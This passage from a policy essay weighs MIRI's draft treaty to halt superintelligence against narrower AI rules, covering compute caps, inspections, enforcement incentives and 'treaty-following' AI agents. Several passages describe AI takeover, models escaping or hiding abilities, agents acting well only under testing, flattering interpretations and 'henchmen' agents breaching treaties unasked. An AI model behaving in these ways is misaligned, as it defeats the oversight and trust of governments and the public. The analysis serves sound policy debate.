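| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |

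People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The ceiling for new models is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many operations as that ceiling allows to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it.

A developer with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that could stay undeclared, would need about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one.

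A limit on computing power alone would soon stop working, because better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given ability to about a third each year. If that continued, an ability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring the training. The draft treaty therefore also prohibits research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. It allows research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and be stationed inside some organisations. The MIRI team estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 relevant researchers. It admits that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

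The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. The council could order an inspection at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers, whom members would promise to protect and offer asylum. The version from *If Anyone Builds It* has a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority could order an inspection. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the council of two and says it may never grow.

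Members could attack a project that broke the rules if other means failed, and the other members would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

The halt would have no fixed end and might last for decades. The MIRI team suggests lifting it once alignment researchers have had several years of success, experts agree that their methods work, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a single AI project is under global monitoring.

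The team describes the halt as "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover". It adds that a halt would also help with unstable relations between states, mass unemployment and misuse, so people might support it "even if they are not concerned with misalignment". But the team thinks humanity could probably survive those other dangers, so even the treaty's designers consider them less serious than misalignment and takeover.

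### What each reason would regulate

The reasons that remain if AI is controllable lead to quite different rules:

| Reason | What to regulate | Who must join | What to verify | How long | Effect of a capability cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological misuse | Weights, access to models, DNA sales | Countries with dangerous models or DNA sellers | Safeguards, security, test orders | Until defences catch up | Helps against future models |
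| Cyber misuse | Attacks, and companies that host models | Countries that attack or host | Who attacked, and whether hosts ignored warnings | Permanently | Helps a little, but also holds back defenders |
| Dominance | Training and shares of computing power | The United States and China first | Number and location of chips | While a lasting lead is possible | Helps if it binds every leader |
| Military stability | Deployment in weapons and command systems | Nuclear states and major armies | Conduct, and evidence that forces are not preparing to strike | Permanently | Slows new threats, but leaves current weapons alone |
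| Delegation | Deployment in companies and governments | Countries competing for the same business | Trained staff, working appeals | While competition lasts | Buys some time |
| Reliability standards | Deployment, accident records | Countries that trade in AI agents | Tests and records | Permanently, with updates | Beside the point |
| Benefit-sharing | Access and payments | Countries with leading AI companies | Money paid, services delivered | While poorer countries accept limits | Hurts, because there is less to share |
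| Human rights | Use by police and security agencies, exports | Buyers and sellers of surveillance systems | Purchases and permissions | Permanently | Beside the point |

The danger of dominance is the strongest reason for a cap. The MIRI team argues that if a company aligned a superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it, and that a halt would give governments time to prevent this. The argument is at least as strong if AI is controllable. However, limiting the gap between the two leading countries' computing power would address the same danger and let both continue developing AI. MIRI's council would also give two governments a veto over everyone else's advanced AI, which other countries might regard as a milder form of dominance.

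A halt to training would now come late for preventing misuse. The MIRI team warned that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones. The developers' ratings of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 suggest that these models may already be that dangerous. A ban on training larger models would not stop people from using them, or from using the open-weight models they have already downloaded. It also would not stop police forces from watching demonstrators with face recognition, which is older than any of these models.

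### Measures that several treaties could share

Despite these differences, optimists and pessimists could begin with many of the same steps. MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its treaty all at once. In its suggested path, the United States and China first promise not to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, start tracking chips and share some information. They then set up secure channels between senior officials, disclose what their most important systems can do and warn each other of large training runs. They negotiate limits on training only after these steps.

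Someone worried about hospitals or a surprise attack could support nearly everything before the limits. Incident reports would help investigators of accidents and misuse as well as people looking for signs of rogue AI. A cap requires a register of chips, and so does a limit on each country's share of computing power. Better protection for model weights stops thieves from running a model without safeguards and stops a country outside a halt from developing a stolen model further.

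Even weight security has a drawback, because it also makes a leader's advantage harder to erode. It therefore works better when combined with a limit on the size of the lead.

An opponent of a halt might refuse to help build a chip register because it would make a halt possible later. That concern is reasonable, since MIRI openly hopes a register will have this effect. But moving from counting chips to capping training would still require a new agreement, which a government could reject.

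### Where the designs conflict

MIRI's draft prohibits members from teaching or publishing restricted research, but a benefit-sharing agreement might promise poorer countries that kind of training. Governments could avoid much of this conflict by sharing money or finished services. The rules also conflict over time, because a halt should end when its conditions are met, but people will need permanent protection from police surveillance. If one treaty contained both, ending the halt could also reopen the surveillance rules. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that separate treaties would cover different parts of its own draft, and there is even more reason to separate rules that have different purposes.

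A single AI project is harder to reconcile with a balance of power. Pessimists favour one monitored project partly because rivals in a race may become careless. One project also has fewer places from which a model can leak. But if AI is controllable, a faction that captured the project would control the world's only superintelligence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project has a 5% chance per year of leaking its model and a 2% chance of capture by a faction. If there are three equal projects, a faction has to capture two of them in the same year to dominate, because otherwise the others can resist. If the projects' risks are independent, the chances are:

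| | At least one leak in a year | A faction dominates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One project | 5% | 2% |
| Three projects | 14% | 0.1% |

One project is better unless domination would be at least about five times as bad as a leak. If better security cut each project's risk of a leak to 1%, three projects would be better even if domination were only slightly worse than a leak. Governments therefore have good reason to improve security before deciding how many projects to allow.

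A pessimist would also consider the risk of losing control, which probably grows with the number of projects. An optimist who fears a permanent dictatorship more than a leak would prefer several projects, and would have reasons as serious as the pessimist's.

### Enforcement when the cheat keeps control

Fear of losing control would do part of the work of enforcing a halt. MIRI points out that nobody gains by building a machine that then goes rogue. Suppose that secretly building superintelligence is worth 100 to a government that keeps control of it, and costs that government 1,000 if it loses control. If $q$ is the chance of losing control, the project is worth

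$$100(1-q)-1000q$$

This is negative whenever $q$ is above about 9%, so a government that believed the risk was 20% wouldn't want to cheat even if nobody was watching. If AI is controllable, $q$ is zero and cheating is worth 100. To deter it, other states would have to threaten an expected penalty of more than 100, which means a penalty of more than 200 if they had a 50% chance of catching the project.

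Whistleblowers would also be less likely to come forward. The MIRI team hopes that people working on a secret project will report it because they are afraid of what they are building. An engineer who knows that the system will obey has less reason to be afraid and may think it will protect his country.

The promise not to retaliate would also be harder to keep. If any superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a country whose data centre has been bombed might accept that the attackers were protecting it as well as themselves. But the attack would look like an attempt to keep a rival weak if the system would have obeyed its owner. The attackers' claim of self-defence would be less convincing, because they would have to show that the owner meant to harm them or couldn't keep the system secure.

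If AI can be controlled, most of the other rules are easier to enforce, because governments can't blame a breach on a runaway AI. Most of these rules would also be worth having even if they failed several times, whereas a halt treaty has to work every time, because MIRI expects a single failure to be fatal. The exceptions are rules to prevent engineered pandemics and lasting dominance, because a penalty afterwards may come too late.

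### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes building treaty compliance into AI agents. A government's agents would carry out its orders unless doing so would breach a treaty the government had designated. If states could rely on this, they might need fewer intrusive inspections. A leading country could also make its promise to share future wealth more believable, because its own agents would refuse to break it.

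The proposal responds to what the article calls "henchmen", AI agents that are loyal to their government but indifferent to the law. Unlike human officials, henchmen wouldn't refuse illegal orders, leak them to journalists or fear prosecution, and they might break a treaty without being explicitly told to if they thought it would help their government. Even an honest government would then struggle to convince others that it would comply.

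If an official told a treaty-following agent to disable a foreign power grid, the agent would look for a relevant provision, consider what it could mean and check any rulings on it. It would then estimate the chance that the action would breach the treaty. If that chance was higher than the treaty allowed, the agent would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative.

*Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that current AI isn't reliable enough for this. Legal arguments written by AI and submitted anonymously to a 2025 student competition received average to superior scores, but judges found their substantive analysis weak. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify customary international law but hadn't used that method to reach their answers. An agent's written reasoning may therefore not be its real reasoning. Because training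 can make models tell users what they want to hear, two governments' agents might each interpret the treaty in their own government's favour.

An agent that accepted a 1% chance of breaching the treaty with each action would commit about 100 breaches over 10,000 such actions. A government could also send prohibited work to a department whose agents the treaty didn't cover. Other states might not be able to tell an agent that follows the treaty from one that behaves well only during tests.

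Controllability is also a problem, because a government with the final say over its agents can order them to ignore the treaty, and agents that could refuse that order wouldn't be fully controllable. Two governments could get around this by jointly operating agents whose treaty rules change only when both agree. But either government could still run a different agent on its own computers, so inspectors would have to check which model each data centre was running, though they might not have to read everything the model did. Treaty-following agents would therefore make inspections less intrusive without replacing them, and they would be most useful to governments that already wanted to comply.

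### Whether modest reasons add up to a halt

Even if no single reason justifies a halt once AI is controllable, several together might. This is true only if the same halt would reduce all the dangers and milder rules would not reduce them as much.

In the earlier invented example, a halt that cost 20 broke even with five separate risks because it removed 80% of each, a benefit of 4 per risk. But the comparison of the different reasons suggests that a cap wouldn't reduce every risk that much. Suppose it removes 80% of the risks from new biological tools and from dominance, 20% of those from hacking and excessive delegation, and none from surveillance. The benefits then total 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 10, half the cost.

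If five narrow rules each cost 2 and halved one risk, together they would prevent an expected loss of 12.5 at a total cost of 10. Adding the halt would prevent a further 5 at a cost of 20. Even if the narrow rules failed, the halt wouldn't be worthwhile, because it would prevent an expected loss of 10 at a cost of 20. Its advocates would have to show that the dangers are larger than this, that a cap reduces more of them, or that a halt costs less.

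Pessimists have a good argument about verification. The MIRI team says that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. Five rules on use might look easy to enforce only because nobody has tried. This is a serious objection to any rule that requires inspectors to determine what a model is doing, but it is much weaker against rules they can check outside the computer, by ordering DNA from a supplier or examining what a police force has bought.

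A cap would also cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The MIRI team considers it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would enable at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against. An obedient system could give that technology to whoever asked for it, and governments can't write a narrow rule against a weapon they haven't foreseen. This is probably the best reason for an alignment optimist to take a halt seriously. But it rests on a prediction about systems far beyond today's, and those systems might also produce unforeseen defences and cures.

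Whether to halt now or later depends partly on how hard alignment is. The MIRI team wants to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and a dangerous model may be hard to contain. If AI is controllable, a developer can train a model, test it and secure it, and the model won't escape or hide its abilities unless someone tells it to. Governments could then wait longer before imposing a cap, as long as they could stop developers from cheating on the tests or leaking the weights.

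An optimist's halt would also end sooner, because it would not have to last until alignment researchers had a long record of success. It could end once governments had secured the most dangerous models and agreed on how to stop any one country or company from using them to dominate the rest.
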